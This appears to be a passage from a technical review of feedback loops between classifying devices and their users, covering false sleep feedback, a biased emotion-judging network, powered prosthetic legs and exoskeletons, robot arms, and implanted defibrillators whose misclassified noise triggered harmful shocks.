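Sleep trackers are a good way to test suggestion because people cannot observe their own sleep and may trust the device's score. *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on 63 people with insomnia. When they got up, a watch displayed false feedback, chosen at random, that they had slept well or badly. The feedback biased their reports of how they felt during the day, including how sleepy and tired they were.

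Gavriloff and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in vigilance, measured by reaction times (effect size 0.12), or in how strongly sleep-related cues drew attention (0.20). Questionnaire answers would therefore have appeared to confirm a fatigue detector's false score, but reaction times probably would not have. Massive Science, a science news site, reports an earlier Oxford experiment in which telling people with insomnia that they had slept badly impaired their daytime functioning.

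People without insomnia may be less affected by false feedback about their sleep. Robson, Ellis and Elder studied self-described good sleepers in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (2022). They kept a sleep diary for a week and then received a score of 92 or 22 out of 100, which they believed came from the diary. Among the 46 participants with complete data, the low score had no significant effect on racing thoughts at bedtime, anxiety or reported sleep in the following week. Those who received the low score reported taking an average of 24 minutes to fall asleep, compared with 28 the week before.

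The participants may not have been as healthy as intended. Their average score on a standard sleep questionnaire was 9.28, and scores above 5 usually indicate poor sleep. If poor sleepers are more open to suggestion, the absence of an effect is more convincing. But Robson and colleagues reported only one score and did not measure sleep with a device.

Most users report no harm from real trackers. In the Canadian survey *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, 44.3% of users thought wearing one had improved their sleep, 48.1% noticed no effect and 4.5% thought it had made their sleep worse. But a survey of users would miss anyone who stopped wearing a tracker because it upset them.

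### The same brain-wave index under opposite rules

In a 1995 experiment, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome used people's brain waves to switch a task between manual and automatic control. This changed what people had to do, rather than what they believed about themselves. The experiment began a line of research on biocybernetic loops, in which a bodily signal controls a machine that in turn affects the body.

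The method depends on manual control making people more engaged and automatic control making them less engaged. Negative feedback, which gives the person manual control when the index falls, should then undo each change in engagement. For positive feedback, the researchers deliberately created the conditions for lock-in by reversing the rule, which should reinforce each change and tend to keep the person at one extreme.

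The comparison tests whether the task affects the index. If the index varied at random, reversing the rule would swap the manual and automatic periods but leave the number of switches about the same. A consistent difference between the rules is therefore evidence of an effect. Two of Freeman's three indices failed this test, so even deliberate positive feedback did not reliably produce the expected behaviour with them.

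An index can pass the test without measuring engagement. Manual tracking also involves eye and hand movements, and the electrical activity of muscles can contaminate scalp recordings, particularly in the beta band. An index that detected only this muscle activity would rise during manual control and pass. A researcher could check for this by having people make the same movements during an undemanding task.

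The action in these experiments was also much stronger than a message on a screen, because it gave people a whole task or took one away. A person can disbelieve a message, but a pilot with nothing left to do may well become less engaged even if the reading was wrong.

### Difficulty changes with a fixed error rate

Researchers can study how people respond to mistaken adaptation by deciding in advance how often the machine will be wrong. In a 2024 experiment, people did a set of computer tasks while an eye tracker or a brain-wave sensor appeared to monitor their workload. The researchers ran a sham calibration, but the sensors did not control the difficulty. Instead, the program followed participants' stated preferences for a change in difficulty 70% of the time, in small steps for some people and in jumps of three levels for others. Participants then rated how much they liked the experience.

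This separates people's reaction to adaptation from the quality of any particular classifier. However, accuracy was 70% for everyone, so a difference between the groups could only show an effect of the sensor or the step size.

If errors were independent, two in a row would happen only 9% of the time, without the long runs that make a real loop dangerous.

Asking participants for their preferences also gave the program accurate information for correcting wrong changes. A participant who found the task too hard after a wrong change could ask for an easier one and would usually get it. A classifier might instead misclassify the strain as engagement and raise the difficulty again. Good ratings in such an experiment would therefore be weak evidence of how people would rate a real classifier with the same accuracy.

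### People and a biased classifier

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in total. These experiments came closer to a complete loop, but the change was in how people judged something else, not in their own condition.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and decided whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53.08% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" 65.33% of the time.

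Another 50 people then worked with the network. In each of 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 50.72% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.44% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become significantly more biased.

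Part of the effect came from what people believed about the source of the answers. The share of "more sad" answers in the last block reached only 55.28% when the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, and 54.6% when they presented a person's answers as a network's.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the loop gain. The network turned a human bias of 3.08 percentage points into one of 15.33, about five times as large. By the last block, the second group had a bias of 11.44 points, about three quarters of the network's. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gain of about 3.7, so another round could increase the bias further. Glickman and Sharot did not test this by retraining the network on the second group's answers.

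The gain depends heavily on the training data. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3%. If people again adopted three quarters of that bias, the gain would be 0.75 and the bias would fade. When the answers were random apart from the same small bias, the network's output was "more sad" every time. A classifier of emotions often has to learn from inconsistent ratings, which makes this amplification more likely.

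People also learned much less of the bias in a different task, in which 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots travelling to the right. One algorithm overestimated this percentage by about 25 points. After 30 trials with it, people's average overestimate had risen from 0.62 to 2.66 points, an increase of less than a tenth of the algorithm's bias. A separate group of 50 people spent five blocks with the algorithm, and their overestimate averaged 5.03 points.

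An accurate algorithm had the opposite effect and reduced people's average error in the dot task from 15.03 to 13.48 points. In another group of 50, who worked with it for five blocks, the error fell by 3.55 points. Relative to where they started, people changed as much with the biased algorithm as with the accurate one, but believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. Their own reports would therefore be a poor way to detect a feedback loop that was making them worse.

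The same problem could affect a professional who supervises a device. In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, people who saw biased estimates of other people's emotions changed their own impressions of those people to match. A therapist who keeps seeing the label "tired" on a rehabilitation robot's display might start to see the patient as tired, and so be less likely to correct the robot.

### Strong emotions and a silent signal

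In a virtual-reality study with 20 adults, Argasiński (2026, *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It*) tested whether a machine's actions change how a person feels and whether its sensors register the change. The participants sorted the victims of a bus crash by urgency while the program staged six upsetting events, including an explosion, an aggressive bystander and a miscarriage. Argasiński recorded the participants' feelings, skin conductance and heart activity.

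All six events made people feel much worse, with effect sizes between 1.11 and 1.72. The bystander mainly caused anger, the explosion fear, and the miscarriage sadness and guilt. Yet people did not rate themselves as more activated after any event. Skin conductance rose clearly only for the explosion, a panicking victim and the bystander. The miscarriage had the largest effect on how people felt but caused no clear change in skin conductance or heart measurements.

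| Event | Effect on how pleasant people felt | Effect on skin conductance | Effect on heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | −1.34 | 1.23 | −1.33 |
| Panicking victim | −1.11 | 0.76 | −0.39 |
| Aggressive bystander | −1.32 | 0.64 | −0.45 |
| Bystanders filming | −1.23 | 0.42 | −0.53 |
| Scream | −1.21 | 0.27 | −0.93 |
| Miscarriage | −1.72 | 0.18 | −0.47 |

The signals mostly followed how sudden an event was, not how much it upset people. So an alarm or an abrupt stop is more likely to affect a device's next reading than a discouraging remark. The heart also slowed after the explosion and the scream, as it did before Parrotta's shocks, so a device that treats a fast heartbeat as a sign of fear would have misread the reactions to both events.

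When the sensor doesn't register a person's reaction, the loop is broken, so an error can't feed back, but the device can't correct it either. If a coaching program's remarks quietly distress someone and the sensor registers nothing, nothing prompts the program to stop.

The choice of baseline could hide this problem. Compared with passive rest, five of the six events seemed to raise skin conductance. Two of these effects disappeared when Argasiński compared each event with a period of similar activity. The robot coach's designer failed to make this comparison.

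The study was small, with usable skin data from only 16 to 18 people per event. People rated their feelings after each event, so they may have missed a brief surge of activation. Argasiński did not let the signals determine the next event, but doubts that a program could regulate people's emotions this way.

### Whether the effects could sustain a loop

Most of these experiments ended too soon to show whether the effects last.

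| Experiment | What people received | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Parrotta and colleagues | A minute of false heartbeats before each shock | Just after the shock |
| Ikarashi and colleagues | Six minutes of a flashing hand | During the three minutes afterwards |
| Gavriloff and colleagues | One false sleep score in the morning | That afternoon |
| Robson and colleagues | One false sleep score | One week later |
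| Glickman and Sharot | 300 trials with a biased network | During the last trials |

Only Robson and colleagues followed people for days after a false reading, and they found no effect. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed on whether the learned bias persists. In their experiment, people's own small bias disappeared with practice before they interacted with the network, so the learned bias might also fade if the network were removed.

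A short-lived effect can still sustain a loop if the device repeats its label before the effect wears off and each label makes the next much more likely. Suppose a calm person's readings follow a bell curve and the device labels any reading above a threshold "stressed". If a false label raises the next reading by half a standard deviation, it raises the chance of another false label by at most 20 percentage points, a gain of 0.2. With that gain, each false label leads on average to a quarter of an extra one (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 and so on). An average of nine extra labels would require a gain of 0.9, and therefore a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations.

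If a fatigue detector applied one threshold to everyone's reaction times, the effect of 0.12 in Gavriloff's vigilance result would change the chance of a "tired" label by at most 5 percentage points. This calculation doesn't work for the effect sizes from Parrotta and Argasiński, which describe how consistently people changed rather than how large the change was compared with the normal spread of readings.

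Effects can also build up. If 60% of each shift carried over to the next reading, as in the stress model, repeated labels that each added half a standard deviation would eventually raise the readings by 1.25 standard deviations. That would raise the chance of another false label by at most 47 percentage points. A label alone is therefore unlikely to cause lasting errors in a device that reads the body, unless the user is unusually suggestible or already close to the threshold.

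Self-reports are more vulnerable, since people changed them in response to false readings of both stress and sleep. An app that displays the word "stressed" and immediately asks "Are you stressed?" could get a yes every time. The most relevant missing experiment would give people with insomnia a false sleep score every morning for several weeks and measure both their reports and their sleep.

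## Experiments with prosthetic limbs and robot arms

A motorised prosthetic knee acts on its user by applying force. If the leg's classifier mistakes level walking for another activity, the knee may behave differently within the same step, so researchers can measure the effect on the user almost at once. They have paid much less attention to how the disturbed step affects the classifier.

### How a powered leg selects a walking mode

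*Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* (Tucker, Olivier and colleagues, 2015) divides the control of powered legs and braces into three levels. At the highest level, a classifier identifies the activity, or mode, such as standing, level walking or stair descent. The middle level converts the mode into a target behaviour for the joint at each phase of the step, and the lowest level drives the motor.

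The classifier may combine electrical signals from the wearer's remaining muscles with the angle of the knee and the force on the leg. Once it has selected a mode, a typical controller makes the motor imitate a damped spring:

τ = −K(θ − θ₀) − Bω

Here τ is the torque (turning force) at the joint, θ is the joint's angle and ω is the speed at which the joint turns. The mode and the phase of the step determine the stiffness K, the damping B and the spring's resting angle θ₀.

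Suppose, with invented numbers, that the knee is momentarily still at an angle of 15°. In walking mode, a stiffness of 2 newton-metres per degree and a resting angle of 5° give a straightening torque of 20 newton-metres. If the classifier switches to a mode with a stiffness of 4 and a resting angle of 0°, the torque triples to 60, even though the wearer has not changed what they are doing. The knee straightens too soon, and the wearer tenses other muscles to stay upright. The classifier then receives unusual joint angles, forces and muscle signals.

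This loop is unlikely to end in lock-in, because a person walking on level ground doesn't start climbing stairs when the leg selects the wrong mode. The greater danger is that the person's movements become harder to classify, just as over-articulated speech was harder for some recognisers to classify.

### Errors inserted into a powered knee

Zhang, Liu and Huang studied the effect of wrong modes by replacing the classifier with a program designed to make mistakes. In a preliminary experiment in 2012, one able-bodied man wore a powered knee on an adaptor and walked on a treadmill, with a harness and parallel bars to protect him from falling. He had practised for 30 hours. During level walking, the program switched the knee to standing, ramp ascent or ramp descent for 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds in one of five phases of the step. The man reported whether he felt stable.

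None of the 100-millisecond errors made him feel unstable. At 300 milliseconds, the result depended on the phase and the false mode.

| What the knee should be doing | Switched to standing | Switched to ramp ascent | Switched to ramp descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending as the foot takes weight | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |
| Straightening under the body | Stable | Unstable | Stable |
| Preparing to leave the ground | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
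| Bending as the leg swings | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Straightening before landing | Stable | Stable | Stable |

The knee normally bends a little on landing to cushion the impact. In ramp-ascent mode it bent too far, as if the leg were buckling. In standing mode it bent too little and too late, which can push the body suddenly upwards. Standing mode also kept the knee too straight during the swing, so the leg could catch on the ground.

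The researchers also calculated how much each error changed the mechanical work at the knee, which is torque multiplied by rotation speed, added up over time. The errors that felt unstable generally changed the work more, but there was no single safe limit. A reduction of 0.3 joules felt unstable while the foot was taking weight, but some reductions of about 2 joules just before the swing did not.

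The larger study in 2014 tested four types of error on five able-bodied people and two people with above-knee amputations. It assessed their balance through measurements and their own reports. NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* reports that users did not notice some of the errors, especially short ones and those that occurred when the leg carried no weight. The most disruptive errors involved a large change in mechanical work. The pattern from the first volunteer therefore appeared in a more varied group, although two amputees are too few to show how much wearers differ.

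Xsens, a maker of motion sensors, describes how the same laboratory measured balance in two amputees on level ground and a ramp. The researchers used 17 body-worn sensors to calculate whole-body angular momentum, a measure of how strongly the body is rotating forwards or backwards. In one person's recordings, a 100-millisecond error at heel contact had no effect on this momentum, while a 300-millisecond error pitched the body forwards.

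Zhang, Liu and Huang proposed judging classifiers by their "critical errors", those that disturb the wearer's balance. If one classifier makes 20 errors in 1,000 steps, two of them critical, and another makes only ten, five of them critical, the second is more accurate but more dangerous. The review *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses* reports accuracies from 75% to 99% but says it is unclear how these figures relate to the way people walk. It also reports that classifiers most often confuse ramps with level ground. In the 2012 experiment, 300-millisecond ramp errors felt unstable in three of ten combinations, compared with three of five for standing errors, so the most common errors may not be the worst.

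A count of critical errors depends on the whole device, because a weaker motor could make the same false label harmless. It reflects how predictions lead to actions and how those actions affect the wearer. It may miss errors that change the next signal without making the wearer feel unstable.

### Adjustments that outlast an error

People can hide the effect of an error by moving differently. Wu, Baum and colleagues, in *Users Maintain Task Accuracy and Gait Characteristics During Missed Exoskeleton Actuations*, tested 15 people wearing a powered exoskeleton on both ankles, which normally helped them push off at the end of each step. After half an hour of practice, they walked 1,900 strides on a treadmill while aiming their heels at a target, and the exoskeleton gave no push on 32 of them.

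The missed pushes did not significantly affect step length, step width or accuracy. People compensated for the weaker push by bending the hip further. Their hip and knee movements still differed from normal on the next stride, and their ankle movement took about five strides to recover. Measuring only foot placement would have missed these changes, but a sensor on the leg would have registered them.

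Some of the after-effect came from the device, however, because the exoskeleton restored its push gradually over the next one to three strides. So the experiment doesn't show how long people would keep compensating if full assistance returned at once.

Wu and Stirling (2024), in *Emergent Gait Strategies Defined by Cluster Analysis When Using Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms*, raised the error rate to as much as 10% and analysed only strides on which the exoskeleton pushed normally. They sorted the walking of 22 people into five patterns. Only one combined accurate steps with low muscle effort, which was the purpose of the device. In three others, people stayed accurate but used the muscles around the hip or ankle more. In the fifth, people limited their effort but landed an average of 241 millimetres from the centre of the target, beyond the permitted 160.

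Some people abandoned the efficient pattern after experiencing higher error rates. Michigan Robotics quotes Wu as saying that some participants bent their hips more after a missed push, even when the exoskeleton was helping at the right time again. An error can therefore affect the signals from later steps, even if the device works correctly on those steps.

These experiments measured the person's movements and muscles, but not whether the exoskeleton's next reading became less accurate. Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* that it might, because a learned controller still makes a prediction when its input no longer resembles the training data, and the exoskeleton acts on that prediction. They therefore trained seven neural networks on normal walking and jogging and switched the assistance off when the networks disagreed.

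In an outdoor test with three new users, the system scored 89.3 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed detections and false alarms. The training data included movement with and without assistance, which matters in a closed loop because switching the assistance off changes how the wearer moves. But the unfamiliar movements used to develop the system were activities such as jumping and walking backwards, which are probably easier to recognise than a walk slightly altered by an earlier error.

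### Correcting a noisy muscle signal

A user's response can also reduce an error. Hahne, Markovic and Farina (2017), in *User adaptation in Myoelectric Man-Machine Interfaces*, measured this by comparing live control with recordings in which nobody could respond. Ten able-bodied people moved a cursor by contracting their forearm muscles, while eight electrodes recorded the muscle activity.

The experiment compared two decoders, programs that convert muscle signals into commands. The first, linear discriminant analysis, is a classifier that assigned the signals to one of eight directions or to rest. The strength of the contraction determined how far the cursor moved in that direction. The second, linear regression, converted the signals directly into a position, so the cursor could move smoothly in any direction.

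Hahne and colleagues asked people to hold the cursor on a target while compensating for noise added to one electrode's signal. They also added the same kind of noise to recordings of undisturbed control. When the noise increased steadily, they measured how long the cursor's error took to rise 0.3 units above its starting level, where one unit was the distance for a maximal contraction.

| Decoder | Recordings | Live control |
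|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 3.10 seconds | 3.47 seconds |
| Linear regression | 5.22 seconds | 9.53 seconds |

The difference between the regression decoder and the classifier was statistically significant in live control but not in the recordings. When noise suddenly appeared during live control, the error with regression jumped from 0.05 to a peak of 0.19 units, then fell to 0.08 as people adjusted their contractions. With the classifier, the error rose from 0.12 before the noise to 0.49 at the end.

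A smooth output may be easier to correct, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the target is directly to the right and noise rotates the decoded direction by 30°. With regression, the cursor's direction is off by 30°, and if the user's first adjustment removes 5°, the error visibly shrinks to 25°. A classifier whose directions are 45° apart selects the neighbouring direction whenever the rotation exceeds 22.5°, so the cursor's direction is off by 45° both before and after the same adjustment. The user sees no improvement and may try something else, although removing another 3° would have made the classifier select the correct direction.

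The classifier does have the advantage that a rotation of 20° would cause no visible error. Hahne and colleagues suggest a second explanation for their result: once the noise is present, there may sometimes be no contraction that produces the right class. More practice would help with the first problem but not the second, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The classifier was also harder to use before the researchers added any noise. People reached 72% of the targets with it and 99% with regression. Three people later tried a version with fewer directions, which removed most of this disadvantage, and the noise had a similar effect. The difference between the decoders was smaller for the one amputee who took part. Sudden noise raised his error from 0.04 to 0.21 with the classifier and from 0.07 to 0.18 with regression.

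All four links of the loop were active in the live tests, but the participants were controlling a cursor, and a cursor error can't make anyone stumble. Even with regression, the error took about a second to peak before it began to fall. A person who lands on a prosthetic knee that responds wrongly may have much less time to correct it.

*A Mode-Unified, Continuous, and Biomimetic Control Strategy* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a smooth output to a prosthetic leg. It replaces separate modes for level ground, ramps and stairs with settings that vary continuously with the slope. A small error in the slope estimate should therefore change the force only slightly, whereas a wrong mode can change it abruptly. Ten people with above-knee amputations used the leg up and down slopes of up to 35°, including a ramp and a staircase whose steepness was not in the data used to build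 the controller. However, the experiment mainly tested how closely the leg reproduced normal movement, not how wearers would respond if its slope estimate was wrong. The controller also still divides each step into phases, so it can act at the wrong moment.

### Over-correcting a robot arm

People can also correct a machine too strongly. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues describe a robot arm that carries a cup past a pitcher. The user wants the arm to keep its distance from the pitcher and pushes it away, and the robot updates its estimate of the user's preference after each push. If the push is too hard, the estimate overshoots and the user has to push the arm back the other way. The arm can then alternate between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it without settling.

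The user's preference stays the same throughout, and the feedback travels through the pushes. Let e be the error in the robot's estimate and s the change that a push causes in it. Mehta and colleagues show that the error shrinks if

s² − 2es < 0

For a single preference, this means the change must be in the right direction and less than twice the error. If the error is 1, a change of 1.5 leaves an error of −0.5, but a change of 2.5 leaves −1.5. The gain must again lie between −1 and 1, but here it depends partly on the user's strength and timing.

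Their remedy is a neural network that adjusts each update so that a wider range of pushes meets the condition. Before use, they train it on simulated people who make random mistakes, and they assume that some preferences are more likely than others. The adjustment cannot be larger than the original update.

In simulations of a robot arm and of highway driving, the new rule learned more accurately than four alternatives when the simulated people behaved as expected. When they made much larger mistakes, it was still the best in the robot-arm task but no better than most alternatives in the driving task. When the assumptions about their preferences were wrong, it performed about as well as the existing methods.

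Twelve people then taught three tasks to a real arm. With the new rule, they spent less time correcting the arm than with two older methods, and its final path was closer to the one they had tried to teach. With the older methods, some people gave up after a few corrections. The study did not test the simple rule that motivated the work, and the researchers measured correction time and path quality, not oscillation. The study therefore shows that the new rule made teaching easier, but provides only indirect evidence that the rule prevented instability.

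Mehta and colleagues warn, however, that if the adjustment is too strong, it can override the user and pull the estimate towards a preference the designer expected. The robot would then converge on the wrong estimate for someone with an unusual preference.

### Real errors and the next misclassification

Inserting errors at random avoids the ambiguity in the field data on speech recognition, where difficult phrases could explain repeated failures. If a program chooses when an error occurs, a stumble right afterwards is much more likely to have been caused by that error.

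*Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* notes that error rates are much higher when a person changes from one activity to another than during steady walking. Errors at these transitions can be especially destabilising, for example at the top of a staircase. The leg may need to be in stair-descent mode when the foot lands on the first step, so the classifier has to predict this before its sensors record any contact with the stairs. The 2012 experiment inserted errors only during steady treadmill walking, so its results may understate the danger of real errors.

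The inserted errors were also brief, and the wearer had three to five normal gait cycles to recover between them. Real errors can last longer. *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* reported average delays of 300 to 1,000 milliseconds in recognising a change of activity. That exoskeleton is flexible, so an immediate fall is less likely than with a prosthetic knee, but repeated mismatches could still increase the wearer's effort and risk of falling over time.

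To find out whether one error causes the next, researchers could run a real classifier in the background while a program inserts errors. They would then compare the classifier's error rate on the step after an inserted error with its error rate after an undisturbed step. If the rate rose from 2% to 12%, the gain over one step would be about 0.1, and most errors would lead to no others. The gain could be higher on stairs or after several errors in a row.

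Such a test would need accurate records of when each activity began. In *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, researchers marked the transitions by hand. When they allowed a wider transition period around each mark, the error rate fell for every participant, which suggests that badly timed marks caused some of the apparent errors. One late mark could produce several false errors in a row, which could look like a self-sustaining loop.

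Researchers have tested real classifiers with people in the loop, but usually to study something other than unstable feedback. *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* compared a fixed classifier with one that adapted to changes in the wearer's muscle signals, and recorded both accuracy and feelings of instability. The adaptive classifier recovered its accuracy as the signals changed across sessions. But the signals could have changed for many reasons, so the recovery doesn't show whether the classifier's earlier errors contributed to the change.

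In many recent studies, the classifier's output still does not affect the device. In *Two-Stage Personalized Gait Phase Estimation in Stroke Survivors During Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* (2026), five people walked with a powered knee exoskeleton, but the program that estimated the phase of each step only analysed the recordings afterwards. *Integrated Multi-Terrain Locomotion Recognition and Knee-Exoskeleton Assistance for Load Carrying* points out that high accuracy on recordings is not enough for a working assistance system, because predictions may fluctuate from one short stretch of signal to the next. Zhang, Liu and Huang's results suggest that the wearer may barely notice a false prediction that lasts no more than 100 milliseconds, but they did not test rapid switching back and forth.

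*User-Tailored Learning to Forecast Walking Modes for Exosuits* (2026) tested a closed loop, in which a soft wearable robot changed its assistance according to the predicted walking mode. One woman climbed 91 stairs, walked 98 metres on level ground and descended 72 stairs, pressing a switch whenever she changed activity. The predictions closely matched her switch presses, but the researchers assessed the match only qualitatively. A single successful walk contains too few errors to show whether one wrong prediction makes another more likely.

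## Records from implanted heart and brain devices

Implanted heart devices, unlike experimental exosuits, have acted on automatic classifications in patients for decades, and they store the signals their decisions are based on. Regoli, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *Arrhythmic episodes in patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator*, collected 5,147 episodes from a study of only 196 Swiss patients. Most of these devices use hand-written rules with thresholds that a doctor can adjust, so their records are evidence about the feedback loop but not about machine learning in particular.

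### How a defibrillator classifies a rhythm

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart through a lead, a wire that usually ends in one of the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. Its rules are designed mainly to detect two dangerous rhythms. In ventricular tachycardia, the ventricles beat too fast but in an organised way. In ventricular fibrillation, they quiver and pump almost no blood, so the person soon loses consciousness and, without treatment, dies. Fast rhythms can also begin in the atria, the upper chambers. These are usually less urgent, and doctors call a shock for one of them inappropriate.

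The classifier starts with the time between heartbeats. *Once a saint, now a sinner* (Mondal, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings of one patient's device.

| Zone | Lowest rate (beats per minute) | Intervals needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower ventricular tachycardia | 150 | 18 | Up to three bursts of pacing, then shocks |
| Faster ventricular tachycardia | 181 | 16 | Up to three bursts of pacing, then shocks |
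| Ventricular fibrillation | 214 | 12 | One burst while the device charges, then shocks |

The rate alone doesn't show where a rhythm began. If the atria beat faster than the ventricles, this device also checks whether the ventricular beats are regular and whether their shape matches a stored template of the patient's normal beat. The devices in Regoli's study had further checks, including one for electrical noise from the lead and one to confirm, just before a shock, that the fast rhythm was still present.

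Pacing is a burst of small pulses, slightly faster than the heartbeat, that can interrupt the circulating electrical wave that often sustains a tachycardia. A shock is much stronger and resets the whole heart at once. The loop normally works as negative feedback, and in Regoli's study pacing ended 1,207 of 1,208 episodes.

### Noise that led to real fibrillation

A European consensus statement by Lenarczyk, Zeppenfeld and colleagues (2024), *Management of patients with an electrical storm or clustered ventricular arrhythmias*, includes a recording of this unstable feedback. A damaged lead in the right ventricle produced electrical noise, which the classifier mislabelled as ventricular fibrillation. The device responded with a shock, which started real ventricular fibrillation.

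A shock can cause fibrillation because heart muscle needs a moment to recover electrically after each beat, and a strong pulse during that moment can set off chaotic activity. Doctors sometimes do this on purpose to check that a new device can end fibrillation.

The consensus statement shows the recording without the patient's story, but *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!* (Fontoura, Silvestrini and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case in detail. A 19-year-old man with congenital heart disease had carried a defibrillator for about five years, and it had never treated him. The device detected fibrillation when 10 of 14 intervals were shorter than 280 milliseconds. Ten such intervals take less than three seconds, so a brief run of noise could satisfy the rule.

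One day in 2018, a man's implanted defibrillator repeatedly misclassified noise on its lead as fibrillation. Some bursts of noise stopped early enough for the device to cancel the shock. One lasted longer and caused a shock, and then the noise subsided. Another caused two more shocks, which started real fibrillation, and the man lost consciousness. The device detected this fibrillation correctly, but needed four more shocks to restore a normal rhythm.

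This record covers all four links, from the false prediction to the next, correct one. It also shows that the sign of the feedback can change within a minute, since a shock can start fibrillation in a beating heart and can also end it. The false label became true, but this was not lock-in because the device then acted to end the state it had caused. The danger remained because the noise persisted after the normal rhythm returned. The doctors switched off the shocks and implanted a new lead. They left the old one in place, so they could only infer that it was damaged.

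*Life-threatening and life-saving inappropriate implantable cardioverter defibrillator shocks* (Pérez-Rodon, Doiny and colleagues, 2017) describes another case, in a 65-year-old woman with long-standing atrial fibrillation, in which the atria quiver while the ventricles go on pumping. Her lead had slipped from the ventricle into the right atrium. The classifier labelled the atrial signal as ventricular fibrillation, and the resulting shock caused actual ventricular fibrillation, which the device then ended by luck.

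The label was now correct, but the device was still sensing the atrium. For about 20 seconds, the atrial signal was sometimes too weak to detect, which delayed the next shock. When the signal strengthened, the device delivered a second shock, which failed, and then a third, which ended the ventricular fibrillation. Because the lead was in the wrong place, the signal largely failed to reflect the patient's most urgent problem. If her atria had been beating normally by then, the device might have delivered no further shocks.

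### Pacing that created a second fast rhythm

Pacing can also cause the arrhythmia that a device has wrongly detected. Mondal's patient had atrial flutter, a fast and regular rhythm in the atria, and the ventricles were beating fast and irregularly in response. The regularity test correctly indicated that the rhythm came from the atria. But the high rate had changed the shape of the beats, and fewer than three of the last ten matched the template closely enough. The device was set to require only one of the two tests to indicate ventricular tachycardia, so it began pacing.

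Pacing the ventricles did not stop the flutter. After the third burst, the ventricles developed their own tachycardia, at 240 beats per minute, while the flutter continued in the atria. The new rhythm was fast enough for the fibrillation zone, so the device delivered a 25-joule shock, which ended both rhythms. The shock was appropriate by then, so a study that counted only inappropriate shocks would miss this case, even though a false label had made the shock necessary.

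The shape test failed only at high ventricular rates, so the classifier was least reliable when it had to choose a treatment. Requiring both tests to agree would have prevented the pacing, but Mondal and colleagues considered this risky because the device might withhold treatment from a patient who had both kinds of tachycardia at once.

They say inappropriate pacing rarely starts a ventricular tachycardia. In an earlier study they cite, two of 79 children received inappropriate pacing, which started a ventricular tachycardia in one of them. Pacing can also worsen a rhythm that the device has labeled correctly. In another study they cite, pacing had an 8.5% rate of accelerating ventricular tachycardia.

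### Shocks, adrenaline and electrical storms

Shocks may also cause further episodes through the nervous system, even if every classification is correct. A patient in an electrical storm has at least three separate episodes of dangerous ventricular rhythm within 24 hours, each needing treatment. Lenarczyk and colleagues warn that repeated shocks are traumatic and cause a surge of adrenaline and related hormones, which may trigger more episodes. They advise doctors to sedate the patient and switch off unnecessary shocks, even technically appropriate ones.

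Deep sedation ended the storm within 15 minutes, with no recurrence over the next day, in 47% of one group of 116 patients whose storms had not responded to drugs. This is consistent with a feedback loop involving pain and fear. But the illness can also arouse the nervous system, and sedation would reduce that arousal too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the shocks.

### Rates and causes of inappropriate therapy

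The share of patients who receive inappropriate therapy varies with the device, the patients and the length of follow-up. Boersma, Amin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer device whose lead lies under the breastbone instead of inside the heart (*Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*). Streitner, Herrmann and colleagues (2013) followed people with weakened hearts who had received a defibrillator as a precaution (*Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy*). Thuraiaiyah, Philbert and colleagues (2024) covered Danish children over four decades (*Implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapy in paediatric patients for primary vs. secondary prevention*). The largest group comes from a 2011 Dutch study by van Rees, Borleffs and de Bie. The review *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable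 Electronic Devices* gives that study's five-year rate.

| Study | Patients | Follow-up | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regoli and colleagues | 196 | Mean of 27.7 months | 5 (2.6%) |
| Boersma and colleagues | 706 | Mean of 12.9 months | 48 (7.1% at one year) |
| Streitner and colleagues | 561 | Median of 49.3 months | 51 (9.1%) |
| Thuraiaiyah and colleagues | 72 | Median of 9.0 years | 9 (12.5%) |
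| van Rees and colleagues | 1,544 | Five years | 18% |

Regoli's figure includes inappropriate pacing, while the others count only shocks. His figure is low partly because the study excluded people with permanent atrial fibrillation. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, a 2019 review, atrial fibrillation was the most common cause of inappropriate shocks in two large older trials. Other fast atrial rhythms came next, followed by "oversensing", in which the device counts a signal that is not a heartbeat as one.

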